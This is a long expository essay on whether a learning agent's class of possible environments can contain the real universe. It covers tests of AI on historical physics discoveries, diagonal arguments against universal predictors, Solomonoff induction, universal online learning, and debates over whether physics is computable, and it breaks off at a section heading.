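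Other researchers want to test models on real scientific revolutions by removing the answer from the training data. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes training a system only on material from before 1905 and testing whether it can develop special relativity. The prompt must not contain hints, and a committee would check the training procedure. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder version, in which a system with knowledge from before 1911 would have to develop general relativity.

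Small versions of such models now exist. According to its developer, *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work but not relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained further with reinforcement learning to reason about why 19th-century physics fails to explain certain experiments, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

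That score is weak evidence of discovery. People who knew the later physics chose the experiments, so the model did not have to notice which of thousands of odd results mattered. Explaining why a theory fails is also easier than producing its replacement. In addition, the standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens, had seen some text from after 1900, according to the description of a sister model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer has since trained a version on pre-1900 text only. A larger model that Willison describes on his weblog, with 13 billion parameters, learned from text up to 1931, which is too late for a test of relativity, though its makers can still measure how surprising later historical events are to it.

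Researchers also disagree about the decisive step towards a new theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a theory can absorb small discrepancies by adjusting its assumptions, but that an unbounded contradiction forces new axioms. It also reports Zahavy's (2026) argument that Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began his work on gravity. Zahavy holds that the new theory came from imagining an observer in a falling lift, and could not have come from compressing data. If he is right, a learner that seeks a new theory only after its predictions fail badly would have waited too long to find general relativity. But one historical case cannot show that there was no other route to the theory. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes Mercury's anomaly among Einstein's starting points, so data played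 some part. That paper divides a physicist's work into induction, formulation, prediction and review, and tests language models on each step separately.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, in addition to the historical tests. If a system found simple theories there but made no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining laws of nature might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find easily. Artificial worlds also avoid the leak that affects the historical models, because no old book describes their laws. But a person has to write those laws, so even this test can use only physics that someone has already thought of.

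## Why not include every possible environment?

A designer who cannot list undiscovered physics could include every possible environment. This class consists of all functions from histories and actions to percept probabilities. It contains the universe almost by definition, because some function describes whatever the world does to an agent's sensors. Even if the world had no laws and the percepts followed no pattern, some function in the class would give each percept a probability of one when it arrived.

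Even this class makes some assumptions. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment as a tree, in which each branch is an action and leads to a node holding the percept that the agent then receives. (The paper's environments are deterministic, while the general class attaches probabilities to the percepts.) In such a tree, the agent and the world interact in separate steps, with one action and one percept at each. The set of possible percepts is fixed in advance, so a robot that later acquires a new kind of sensor needs symbols that its designers reserved for it. The agent and the world also interact only through a fixed channel, which an agent that is part of the world cannot count on.

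Assuming separate steps rules out little, because a machine with a clock and digital sensors gets its data in separate readings even if space and time are continuous.

### A sequence that defeats any predictor

No agent can learn anything over the class of all possible environments. The proof needs only the simplest environments, in which actions have no effect and each percept is a single bit.

Take any predictor, meaning any rule that gives a probability for the next bit based on the bits so far. Now build a sequence against it. If the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, let the next bit be 0, and otherwise let it be 1. Add that bit to the record and repeat. Every bit had a probability of at most one half before it arrived, so after *n* bits the predictor ρ has given the whole record a probability of

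$$\rho(x_1 \dots x_n) \le 2^{-n}$$

After 100 bits, the predictor has given the whole sequence a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. Learning theorists usually measure loss as the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, which here is at least 100 bits. A predictor that always gives both values a probability of one half has a loss of exactly 100 bits on every sequence of that length, so every predictor has a sequence on which it does no better than a coin toss. The class also contains an environment that produces this sequence with certainty, and predicting with that environment would have given a loss of zero. If the predictor must name the next bit, and names 0 when the two are equally likely, it is wrong all 100 times.

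The sequence can look quite ordinary. Laplace's rule, an old method for estimating the bias of a coin, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. For this rule, the construction produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... When there have been more 1s than 0s, the rule gives 1 the higher probability and the next bit is 0. When the counts are equal, the next bit is 1. After 100 bits, the rule has a loss of about 103 bits, even though the pattern is obvious. The rule could be improved to detect alternation, but there would then be another sequence that the improved rule predicts badly.

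A Bayesian mixture has the same weakness, because the environments its prior gives a positive weight can all be put in one endless list. At most ten environments can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a thousand can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and so on, so listing these groups in turn eventually reaches every environment with a positive weight. But Georg Cantor proved that no list can hold all infinite sequences of bits, because one can always build a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first bit, from the second entry in its second bit, and so on. Any prior over all environments therefore gives nearly all of them a weight of exactly zero. The universe is certain to be in the class, but realizability also requires it to have a positive weight, which is not guaranteed.

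Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, connects this with the philosopher Colin Howson's reading of David Hume. Hume held that anyone who argues from the past to the future already assumes that the two are somehow alike. Howson finds that assumption in the choice of which hypotheses get a positive prior, so a prior that included every hypothesis would let us learn without assuming anything.

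### The average over all sequences

We have no reason to expect nature to produce the sequence that is worst for a particular predictor, so a predictor's performance on that sequence may be a poor guide to its usual performance. The best known result about the average case is David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which says that every learning method has the same average success on unseen data if all possible worlds are weighted equally.

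Three-bit sequences are enough to show how this works. Suppose two rules both guess 0 for the first bit. After that, one rule guesses that each bit will be the same as the previous one, and the other guesses that it will be different.

| Sequence | Right guesses by repeating | Right guesses by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
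| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |
| *Total* | *12* | *12* |

Both columns contain one 3, three 2s, three 1s and one 0, in different orders. Any other rule would produce the same scores, because each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses fits exactly one sequence. The sequence that scores 0 is the one the earlier construction produces against that rule.

Counting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin produced the data, and past tosses of a fair coin carry no information about later ones. The assumption also gives almost no weight to sequences with a pattern. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 100-bit sequences can be produced by a program that short. Wolpert's theorem shows that preferring one method to another requires an assumption about which worlds are more likely. It does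 not show that all methods are equally good in a world with regularities.

### Can a computer learn everything that a computer can produce?

One way to shrink the class is to keep only the computable environments, which can all have positive prior weight. In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn to predict all of them.

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. He required that the machine eventually predict any computable sequence correctly, and that its predictions be computable. He then used the construction above to show that these requirements conflict. If the machine's predictions are computable, a program can compute the machine's probability for each next bit and output the less likely value. The resulting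 sequence is computable, but the machine never learns to predict it. This is a diagonal argument, related to Cantor's proof.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, measured how complicated the defeating sequence has to be. The program that generates it consists of the predictor plus a few lines that reverse the predictor's output, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. If the predictor's probabilities can only be approximated, the program calculates them closely enough that the bit it chooses never has a probability much above one half.

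It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must itself take roughly *n* bits to write down. A very simple predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For instance, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence made of a million arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever. Legg and colleagues also proved that once *n* is large enough, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits, although such predictors exist. They estimate that the limit is around 1000 bits.

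One of Putnam's examples was a law that every prime-numbered position holds something red. He argued that scientists could discover this law if it were true, so an adequate method must be able to discover it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and wanted to admit only laws in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Carnap may well be right about physicists, but he could have given laws like Putnam's a low prior weight instead of excluding them.

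Putnam also believed that scientists escape his argument because they wait for somebody to propose a theory. In his method, the scientist accepts the first proposal that still fits the data. This finds the true computable hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, following Kelly, Juhl and Glymour (1994), objects that this only moves the difficulty to the supply of proposals. No program can generate a stream of working hypotheses that includes every computable one, and a Bayesian learner with access to the same stream would do just as well. Humans might come up with hypotheses in a way that no program could match, but nobody knows how to find out whether they do.

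### How the Solomonoff-Levin mixture escapes

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin met Putnam's first requirement by weakening the second. Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964, and Levin later made it mathematically rigorous.

The computable environments are hard to use because no program can list exactly those programs that always produce well-formed probabilities. Some programs run for ever without finishing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. Levin solved this by admitting the defective programs too, which gives the wider class of lower semicomputable environments. For each probability in such an environment, some program produces a series of lower bounds that rise towards the correct value, but the output doesn't show how close they are. A defective environment may leave part of the probability unassigned, as if the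 stream of percepts might stop.

A program can list all lower semicomputable environments, and their weighted mixture is also lower semicomputable. Because the mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, its predictions converge to the correct ones with probability one in any computable environment. But nobody can compute the mixture exactly or tell how good the current approximation is.

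The mixture's predictions are harder to approximate than the probabilities it gives to whole records, because each prediction is a ratio. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the mixture's probability for the extended record divided by its probability for the record so far. The estimates of both numbers rise as the calculation goes on, so their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to show that no program can even approximate these predictions from below. If a program could, it could also output zeros until it had confirmed that the mixture gives the next zero a probability above one half, then output a 1 and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the mixture would repeatedly give the wrong bit a probability above one half. This is impossible, because the mixture learns to predict every computable sequence.

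The mixture's predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but its output never shows when they have settled. If limit-computable predictors count as learning machines, the mixture is not the best of them, because it fails to predict some limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg finds the same problem at every higher level of computability and concludes, as Putnam did, that no universal learning machine can exist.

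The mixture still matches every predictor that an ordinary computer could run, up to a fixed amount of extra loss. But an agent that uses it must stop revising its guess before the next percept arrives. If the agent uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, it is itself a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it.

### A ladder of classes

One can arrange the candidate classes from narrow to broad, assuming for the moment that present physics is computable:

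| Class | An environment belongs if | What could learn to predict in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Present physics | it follows from accepted equations, with constants and starting conditions taken from a list | an ordinary program with enough time, if it can calculate what the equations predict |
| Computable | a program can calculate its probabilities to any precision | no program that finishes its answers, but one that keeps revising them |
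| Lower semicomputable | a program can produce rising lower bounds that approach each probability | the same kind of revising program |
| Limit-computable | a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on each probability | a revising program that can also consult a black box to learn which ordinary programs halt |
| All | any function at all gives its probabilities | nothing |

Extending the set from computable to lower semicomputable environments adds only defective environments, whose probabilities sometimes add up to less than one. If an environment's probabilities always add up to one, a program can raise the lower bounds for all possible percepts until they add up to 0.999, and then no bound can be wrong by more than 0.001. Such an environment is therefore already computable. The defective environments make it possible to build the mixture, but they do not cover any new physics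 of the ordinary kind, so they do not help a designer who fears that the universe is uncomputable.

Whether the real universe fits on the computable level is a question about physics. Sterkenburg remarks that a restriction to any particular level looks arbitrary as a claim about what the world could be like. The levels describe what machines can calculate, and nobody chose them based on evidence about nature.

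### Worlds that mathematics can define

One of the largest classes could seemingly include every environment that mathematicians could define, whether or not a machine could calculate it. Definitions are finite strings of symbols, so they can be listed, and a prior could give each one a positive weight. The class would include any physical theory precise enough to fix the probabilities.

The difficulty is stating which strings are definitions. Suppose a mathematical language could express the statement "string number *k* defines an environment, and that environment gives this percept this probability". The language could then define the weighted mixture of all the environments it can define. It could also define the environment that always produces the bit to which this mixture gives the lower probability. Because that environment is definable, it has some positive weight *w* in the mixture,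 so the mixture must give that environment's output a probability of at least *w*. But by construction the mixture gives the first *n* bits of that output a probability of at most 2^(−n), which eventually falls below *w*. This contradiction means the language cannot express the statement.

The logician Alfred Tarski had shown by the 1930s that a consistent language that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. Such a language therefore cannot pick out which of its strings define an environment, since that would require defining which of its sentences are true.

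A prior that favours simple environments would weight each one according to the length of its shortest definition, but Berry's paradox shows that the language used for the definitions cannot itself define that length. An example is the phrase "the smallest whole number that no one can define in fewer than twenty words", which seems to define that number in fourteen. The contradiction disappears if programs replace definitions. The length of the shortest program is a definite number, although no program can calculate it in every case.

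We can avoid both problems by naming a language and describing it from a richer one. The phrase "all definable environments" does not specify a class, because it names no language. The environments definable in arithmetic do form a legitimate class, and we can use set theory to define a mixture over them. But we can also use set theory to define an environment that defeats this mixture.

### Which classes allow learning?

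A class can be high on the ladder and still be easy to learn. For example, take the class of coins with every possible bias. Most of these coins are outside the computable level because most real numbers are uncomputable, but Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any of them.

Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, asked which classes have a predictor that works for every member, and used two standards of success. The strict standard requires the predicted probabilities to converge to the true ones for the whole future, however distant. The looser standard requires only that the error in predicting the next observation, averaged over time, shrink to zero. Any class whose members can be listed meets both standards, because a mixture of the members works as the predictor. The class of coins with every possible bias meets only the looser one. Each bias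 gives a different long-run fraction of heads, so the strict standard would require a predictor to give every possible fraction a positive probability, which is impossible.

Ryabko's main result is that if any predictor works for a class, then a weighted mixture of some list of its members also works, under both standards. For the coins, the list can consist of all those whose bias is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 1/2 or 7/10. A coin with a bias of 1/√2 is not on the list, but the list contains coins arbitrarily close to it, and the mixture moves towards them. A learner whose closest candidate is one percentage point away cannot get any closer. The same method covers all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. But an agent that explores changes the data it receives, so, as Ryabko notes, it cannot simply use methods designed for stationary sources.

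The weights can determine whether a list works. Suppose that environment number *k* on a list produces *k* zeros and then ones forever, while the real environment produces only zeros. The real environment is not on the list, but for any finite number of steps, some member matches it. If the weights are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the mixture gives the next zero a probability of one half, no matter how many zeros have come before. If the weights are proportional to 1/*k*², that probability is about 99 per cent after a hundred zeros and keeps rising.

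Ryabko also measures the size of a class without relying on computability, by adding up the highest probability that any member gives to each possible record of *n* bits. For the coins, the total after 100 tosses is at most 101. For the class of all deterministic sequences it is 2¹⁰⁰, because every record has a member that predicts it with certainty. If the total grows more slowly than exponentially, a predictor exists. A predictor can also exist when the total grows exponentially. The sequences that end in zeros forever also give a total of 2¹⁰⁰, but they can be listed, so a mixture can learn them.

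One can also leave the laws completely open and restrict the situations in which the learner meets them. Anyone who tries to learn already assumes that learning is possible, and *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) asks whether a method could succeed with no further assumption. The learner receives a stream of situations, and an unknown rule fixes the right answer to each, without noise. The rule can be practically any function, computable or not. A stream allows learning if some method's average error goes to zero whatever the rule is. Hanneke calls a method optimistically universal if it succeeds on every such stream.

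Whether such a method exists depends on how much the learner sees. Hanneke proved that none exists for a learner that stops learning after its training data, except when the possible situations are few enough to list. But one exists for a learner that keeps adjusting to new situations, even if nobody tells it the answers. He left open the case where the learner sees the right answer after every guess, and offered $5,000 for a solution.

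In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) solved the problem with a small change to the standard nearest-neighbour method, which answers each new situation by copying the answer to the most similar past one. That method can fail because the learner may copy many later answers from a few misleading cases. Blanchard's version deletes a case once the learner has copied it twice. He also confirmed Hanneke's conjecture about which streams allow learning. New kinds of situation must become rare, meaning that however one divides all possible situations into a list of kinds, the number of kinds that have appeared must grow more slowly than the number of steps.

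Because of this condition, the result does not conflict with the diagonal argument. If a situation includes the date, or the whole history as it does in a general environment, then every step brings a new kind of situation and learning from the stream is impossible. So a designer can leave the laws open only by assuming that new situations will keep resembling earlier ones. Even then, the guarantee is about the average error in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

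The condition also depends on a limit on how bad a single mistake can be. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) proves that without this limit, learning is possible only if the stream contains a finite number of different situations, in which case memorising the answers is enough.

*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) returns to learners that start with a restricted class of rules. For every class of rules with yes-or-no answers, it determines which streams allow learning and whether one method can learn from all of them. The conditions on the stream are the same whether or not the true rule is in the class. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) lists the case of infinitely many possible answers as an open question.

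Hanneke proved that if there are infinitely many possible situations, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a stream allows learning. In that case, a designer can't use such a test to check whether the world meets Hanneke's condition before relying on it.

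## Is the universe computable?

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain why theorists so often consider only computable environments. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything people would intuitively call computable. Applied to physics, they write, it leads to a stronger thesis that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of a source of random noise. If so, the computable environments are the largest class of interest.

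If the stronger thesis is true, the class contains the universe whatever physicists discover next, so a designer doesn't need to list possible theories of physics. But the designer needs evidence about nature to rely on the stronger thesis, and the evidence for the original thesis is only about calculation.

### From clerks to planets

When Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed their thesis in 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) describes how Turing based his argument on such a person's limits: they can take in only so many symbols at a glance, change one symbol at a time and have a limited memory. A Turing machine can do any calculation that a person with these limits can. Other logicians defined computation in ways that looked quite different, but all the definitions covered the same functions. According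 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, they took this agreement as evidence that they had found the right definition.

None of this evidence concerns planets or atoms, and there is no reason to expect them to be limited to what a human clerk can compute. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, argues that it is a mistake to infer from the Church-Turing thesis that the physical world is computable.

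Turing's student Robin Gandy tried to close the gap by replacing the clerk with a machine. He proved that any machine satisfying four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine (*Physical computation*, Copeland and Shagrir, 2007). Roughly, the principles require the machine to have a limited variety of parts, each responding only to its immediate surroundings. In physical terms, the parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. Nobody disputes the theorem, but whether every possible machine obeys the principles is a question about physics.

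*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) states as a physical principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A Turing machine cannot do this in classical physics, because it works with separate symbols and classical quantities vary continuously. Deutsch proposed a quantum computer instead, while others kept the Turing machine and asked only for a simulation to any desired accuracy. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that nobody had deduced even a relaxed version of Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows how to combine quantum mechanics with gravity.

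Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguished modest versions of the physical thesis from bold ones and defended a modest one. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a super-bold version:

| Thesis | Claim | A question it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computer can compute | Could a new kind of hardware do what no present computer can? |
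| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy | Where will Mercury be in a thousand years? |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can answer every question about how a physical system behaves | Will the planets stay within some fixed distance of one another for ever? |

A designer who relies on the computable class needs something close to the bold thesis. The modest thesis is too weak, because most of what an agent perceives does not come from computers. The super-bold thesis is stronger than necessary, because an environment only has to determine the probabilities for the next percept, not the answer to any question about the entire future.

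### Reasons to expect a computable universe

The most direct evidence that the universe is computable is that computers can simulate much of nature. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues simulated the strong force, which binds quarks together, on a grid of points. They calculated a mass of 936 MeV/c² for protons and neutrons, with an uncertainty of about 4 per cent. The measured value is 939 MeV/c². Copeland and Shagrir agree that known physical laws mostly give rise to computable functions.

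This record may partly reflect selection, because physicists can hardly test a theory if they can't calculate anything from it. If some of nature's laws were uncomputable, physicists would have found the computable ones first. The record is also incomplete. Physicists have struggled for decades to put the weak force on a similar grid, because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

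A second argument starts from the limit on how much information the universe can hold. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation, which puts this limit at 10¹²⁰ bits, or 10⁹⁰ bits without gravity. A world with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states. If a fixed rule with computable probabilities governs how one state follows another, a program can contain the whole rule as a table, so the world is computable. Hibbard concludes that theories of AI should drop infinite sets and use programs with finite memory, for which one can always determine whether they halt.

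The table would need a row for each of 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ states, so nobody could write it down, although computability theory ignores such limits. The argument's main weakness is that Lloyd derived his figure from current physics, so a designer worried that current physics is wrong cannot use it as a guarantee. The figure also applies only to the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us.

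Hutter and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber went further and built complete theories on the assumption that the universe is computable. In 1997 Schmidhuber pointed out that one short program can run every computable universe. The program gives every second step to the first universe, every second remaining step to the next, and so on, so that each one eventually gets as many steps as it needs. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he assumed that the probability distribution from which our universe's history was drawn has a formal description, and showed that histories without short descriptions must then be improbable. In one version of the theory, histories that take a long time to compute are also improbable, which would suggest that apparently random quantum events come from a short, fast program.

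In Hutter's account, a theory of everything consists of two programs. One generates a universe, and the other finds the observer's data inside it. The best theory is the pair with the smallest total length. This rules out using a tiny program that writes out every possible string of bits in turn. Its output contains a complete record of anyone's life, but the program that finds the record must be about as long as the record itself.

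Both theories show what follows if the universe is computable, but neither proves that it is. Schmidhuber acknowledged that most probability distributions have no formal description, so his assumption excludes nearly all of them. Hutter defended his assumption by arguing that supposing the world has some structure is about as safe as supposing classical logic works for reasoning about it. fryolysis (2023), in *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe*, a post in an online group on algorithmic information theory, quotes this defence and finds it unconvincing. The doubt seems justified, because a world can have structure without being computable. For example, a world containing a device that correctly reported which programs halt would be highly structured, but no program could reproduce it.

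Gabriel Leuenberger, replying in the same discussion, suggests assuming only that science is limited to computable models. This assumption is much easier to accept, but it concerns what scientists can do with the class and no longer implies that the universe is in it.

### How chance fits in

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, such as when a radioactive atom decays. Church proved in 1940 that an infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir therefore conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe can produce an unlimited supply of random digits.

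Randomness is no obstacle for a learning agent, because a computable environment only has to give the probabilities of the percepts. A fair coin tossed forever will almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, yet its environment is one of the simplest in the class, since its program outputs one half every time. Lattimore and Hutter allow for this with their source of random noise.

Quantum computers don't take the universe outside the class either, because an ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of everything a quantum computer might do. The calculation may need an impractical amount of memory, however. The state of 300 quantum bits involves 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which exceeds Lloyd's smaller limit on the number of bits in the universe.

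### Waves, point masses and endless decimals

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can turn a computable starting wave into an uncomputable one. Suppose that a wave starts at rest with the same height *f*(*r*) at every point a distance *r* from a centre. In units where it travels a distance of one in a time of one, its height at the centre after that time is

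$$u(0,1) = f(1) + f'(1)$$

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The slope causes the trouble, because a program can sometimes compute a curve's height to any accuracy but not its slope.

To build such a curve, number all possible programs and run them side by side, and let *k*ₙ be the number of the *n*th program that halts. Near *r* = 1, let the starting wave be

$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k_n}\, 2^{-n} \sin\big(2^n (r-1)\big)$$

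The *n*th ripple is never higher than 2⁻ⁿ, so a program can add up the first few dozen ripples and know that the rest hardly affect the height. But the slope of the *n*th ripple at *r* = 1 is 2 to the power of −*k*ₙ, and a program with a low number may halt after an extremely long time and add a large amount to the slope. The height at that point is zero, so the wave that reaches the centre has exactly the height

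$$u(0,1) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k_n}$$

The binary digits of this number record which programs halt, so no Turing machine can compute it.

The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky objected that nobody should expect such a complicated starting wave to arise in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. The example illustrates the first objection. The uncomputable result depends on endlessly finer ripples, and if *r* is in metres, the 33rd ripple already has a wavelength of less than a nanometre. Air and water consist of molecules, so they cannot carry waves that fine.

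Another reason the result may not affect an agent is that any real sensor has some width, so it responds to the average height of the wave over a small region. If the sensor's response varies smoothly across that region, a program can calculate the average from the starting heights without needing the slope. So even if the world obeyed the wave equation exactly, the agent's percepts could be computable.

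Newtonian mechanics has a similar problem. Two point masses can release unlimited energy as the distance between them shrinks to zero. In 1992 Zhihong Xia proved that this energy can make five point masses fling one another infinitely far in a finite time. One light mass travels back and forth between two tightly orbiting pairs, faster and faster, and makes infinitely many trips in that time.

In *Church's thesis meets the N-body problem* (2006), Warren Smith outlined a proof that no Turing machine can simulate Newtonian point masses in general. The result depends on the bodies having no size and on there being no maximum speed. Smith also found that simulation becomes possible under more realistic laws that include some relativistic effects.

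If his proof is correct, idealised Newtonian mechanics falls outside the computable class. A designer in 1850 who chose that class to be safe would have excluded some worlds that the best theory of the time allowed. Those worlds need very special starting conditions, and a computer can easily predict bodies that stay well apart, as the real planets do. But the example shows that a theory can look mechanical and give excellent predictions for two centuries without being computable in every case.

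The constants of nature might also be uncomputable, as most real numbers are. If the strength of the electromagnetic force is uncomputable, no program can give exactly the right probabilities for every experiment.

Piccinini used a related argument to show that most physical processes are uncomputable in a continuous world. Copeland and Shagrir reply that a Turing machine can approximate the sum of two uncomputable numbers to any precision, as long as it receives good enough approximations of the two numbers. Their reply saves the bold thesis, but it is less useful for a class of environments, because each environment is a complete program that receives no better values of the constants as it runs. The program can contain a constant to a thousand decimal places, which is more than enough for any experiment so far, but its probabilities are then very slightly wrong.

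Uncomputable starting conditions can make an agent's observations uncomputable even when the laws involve no randomness. For example, suppose a particle's position is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and loses any whole part, and the agent sees only whether the particle is in the left or the right half. The readings give the binary digits of the starting position, so an uncomputable start produces an uncomputable sequence. But if the starting position was chosen at random, with every value equally likely, the readings have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. Whether the computable class contains this world therefore depends on whether the starting position counts as part of the environment or as one of its random outcomes.

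### A computer that outlives its user

General relativity seems to allow a machine that carries out infinitely many steps while its user waits an hour. Pitowsky and the mathematician István Németi both proposed such machines in 1987. Both proposals depend on what is now called a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, in which the machine can run forever and a signal from any step can reach the user before a fixed, finite time has passed on the user's clock.

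In the version by Németi's group, described by Copeland and Shagrir, an ordinary computer stays on Earth and an observer flies into a large, slowly rotating black hole. The machine works like this:

1. The observer sends the computer a program and writes down "never halts".
2. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if it halts.
3. As the observer approaches the black hole, time on Earth runs faster and faster from the observer's point of view, without any upper limit.
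4. If the signal arrives before a certain moment on the observer's clock, the observer changes the answer to "halts". After that moment, the computer's entire future is over, so an unchanged answer must be right.

No Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Shagrir and Pitowsky, in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, argue that a physical device that could do this would not contradict the original thesis about calculation but may be a counterexample to Gandy's claim about machines.

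Németi's group maintains that the machine violates no accepted physical principle and that people might one day build one. John Earman and John Norton pointed out that the signals gain energy on the way in and could destroy the observer. The computer must also run forever with unlimited memory, which conflicts with Lloyd's limit on information. Németi and others have proposed solutions to the signalling and memory problems, but these assume that general relativity holds in extreme conditions, where most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace it.

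If an agent could build the machine, the universe would fall outside the class, even if the agent never built it. An environment specifies what would follow every possible action, including those the agent never takes. If the agent could build the machine and query it, the true environment would have to include the machine's answers.

Robert Geroch and James Hartle (1986) found a possible source of uncomputability in quantum gravity. In one approach, physicists calculate probabilities by adding up contributions from every possible four-dimensional spacetime, including those with different numbers of holes and handles. The sum seems to require a list that includes each such shape exactly once. No program can produce that list, because Andrei Markov proved in 1958 that no program can always tell whether two descriptions are of the same four-dimensional shape.

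The argument works only if the correct theory includes all these shapes and counts each of them once, and nobody knows whether it does. Even if it does, a program might be able to calculate the same total using another formula. Geroch and Hartle write, in passages quoted by Copeland and Shagrir, that uncomputable theories might be "forced upon us" and should trouble physicists no more than unsolvable problems trouble mathematicians. Physicists could still test an uncomputable theory by working out its predictions to a few decimal places, although each further place might require a new idea.

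### Undecidable questions about computable worlds

Some well-known results about undecidability in physics do not bear on whether the universe belongs to the computable class. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle that bounces between mirrors in a square and whose motion simulates a universal Turing machine. Although no program can determine in every case whether the particle will ever enter a certain part of the square, a program can calculate its position after any number of bounces, given its starting position precisely enough.

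The most famous recent example is the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy of a material and the next one up. Some materials have a gap, and others have a continuous range of energies immediately above the lowest. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can take a description of how a material's particles interact and always tell whether the material has a gap. They did this by designing interactions on a two-dimensional grid of atoms so that whether there is a gap depends on whether a particular program halts.

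Cubitt's group admitted that the materials in the proof are highly artificial. The proof also concerns grids that grow without limit. For a grid of a given size, a program can calculate the energies to any desired accuracy. But a material could look gapless at every size tested and then develop a gap at some larger size, and no general method can predict that size. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the result threatens the super-bold thesis but not the bold one.

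In 2025 Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino argued, in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, that no computable theory can describe the whole of reality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A complete theory of quantum gravity would consist of axioms, from which calculation would generate space, time and everything in them.
2. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin set related limits.
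3. So some physical facts lie beyond the reach of any calculation, and a complete theory needs a "non-algorithmic" kind of understanding as well.
4. Any simulation runs on calculation, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

The third step does not follow from the second. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will die out, so any consistent set of axioms leaves some truths about the game unprovable. But a short program can compute every step of the game without proving anything about the pattern's fate. The same could be true of the universe. To rule out a computable universe, Faizal and colleagues would have to find an undecidable statement that affects what happens at some definite place and time, and Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

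Their appeal to non-algorithmic understanding also resembles the physicist Roger Penrose's conjecture that no program can produce certain mathematical insights. If brains produce such insights by physical processes, the bold thesis is false. Copeland and Shagrir describe the conjecture as highly controversial.

### Could an observation settle the question?

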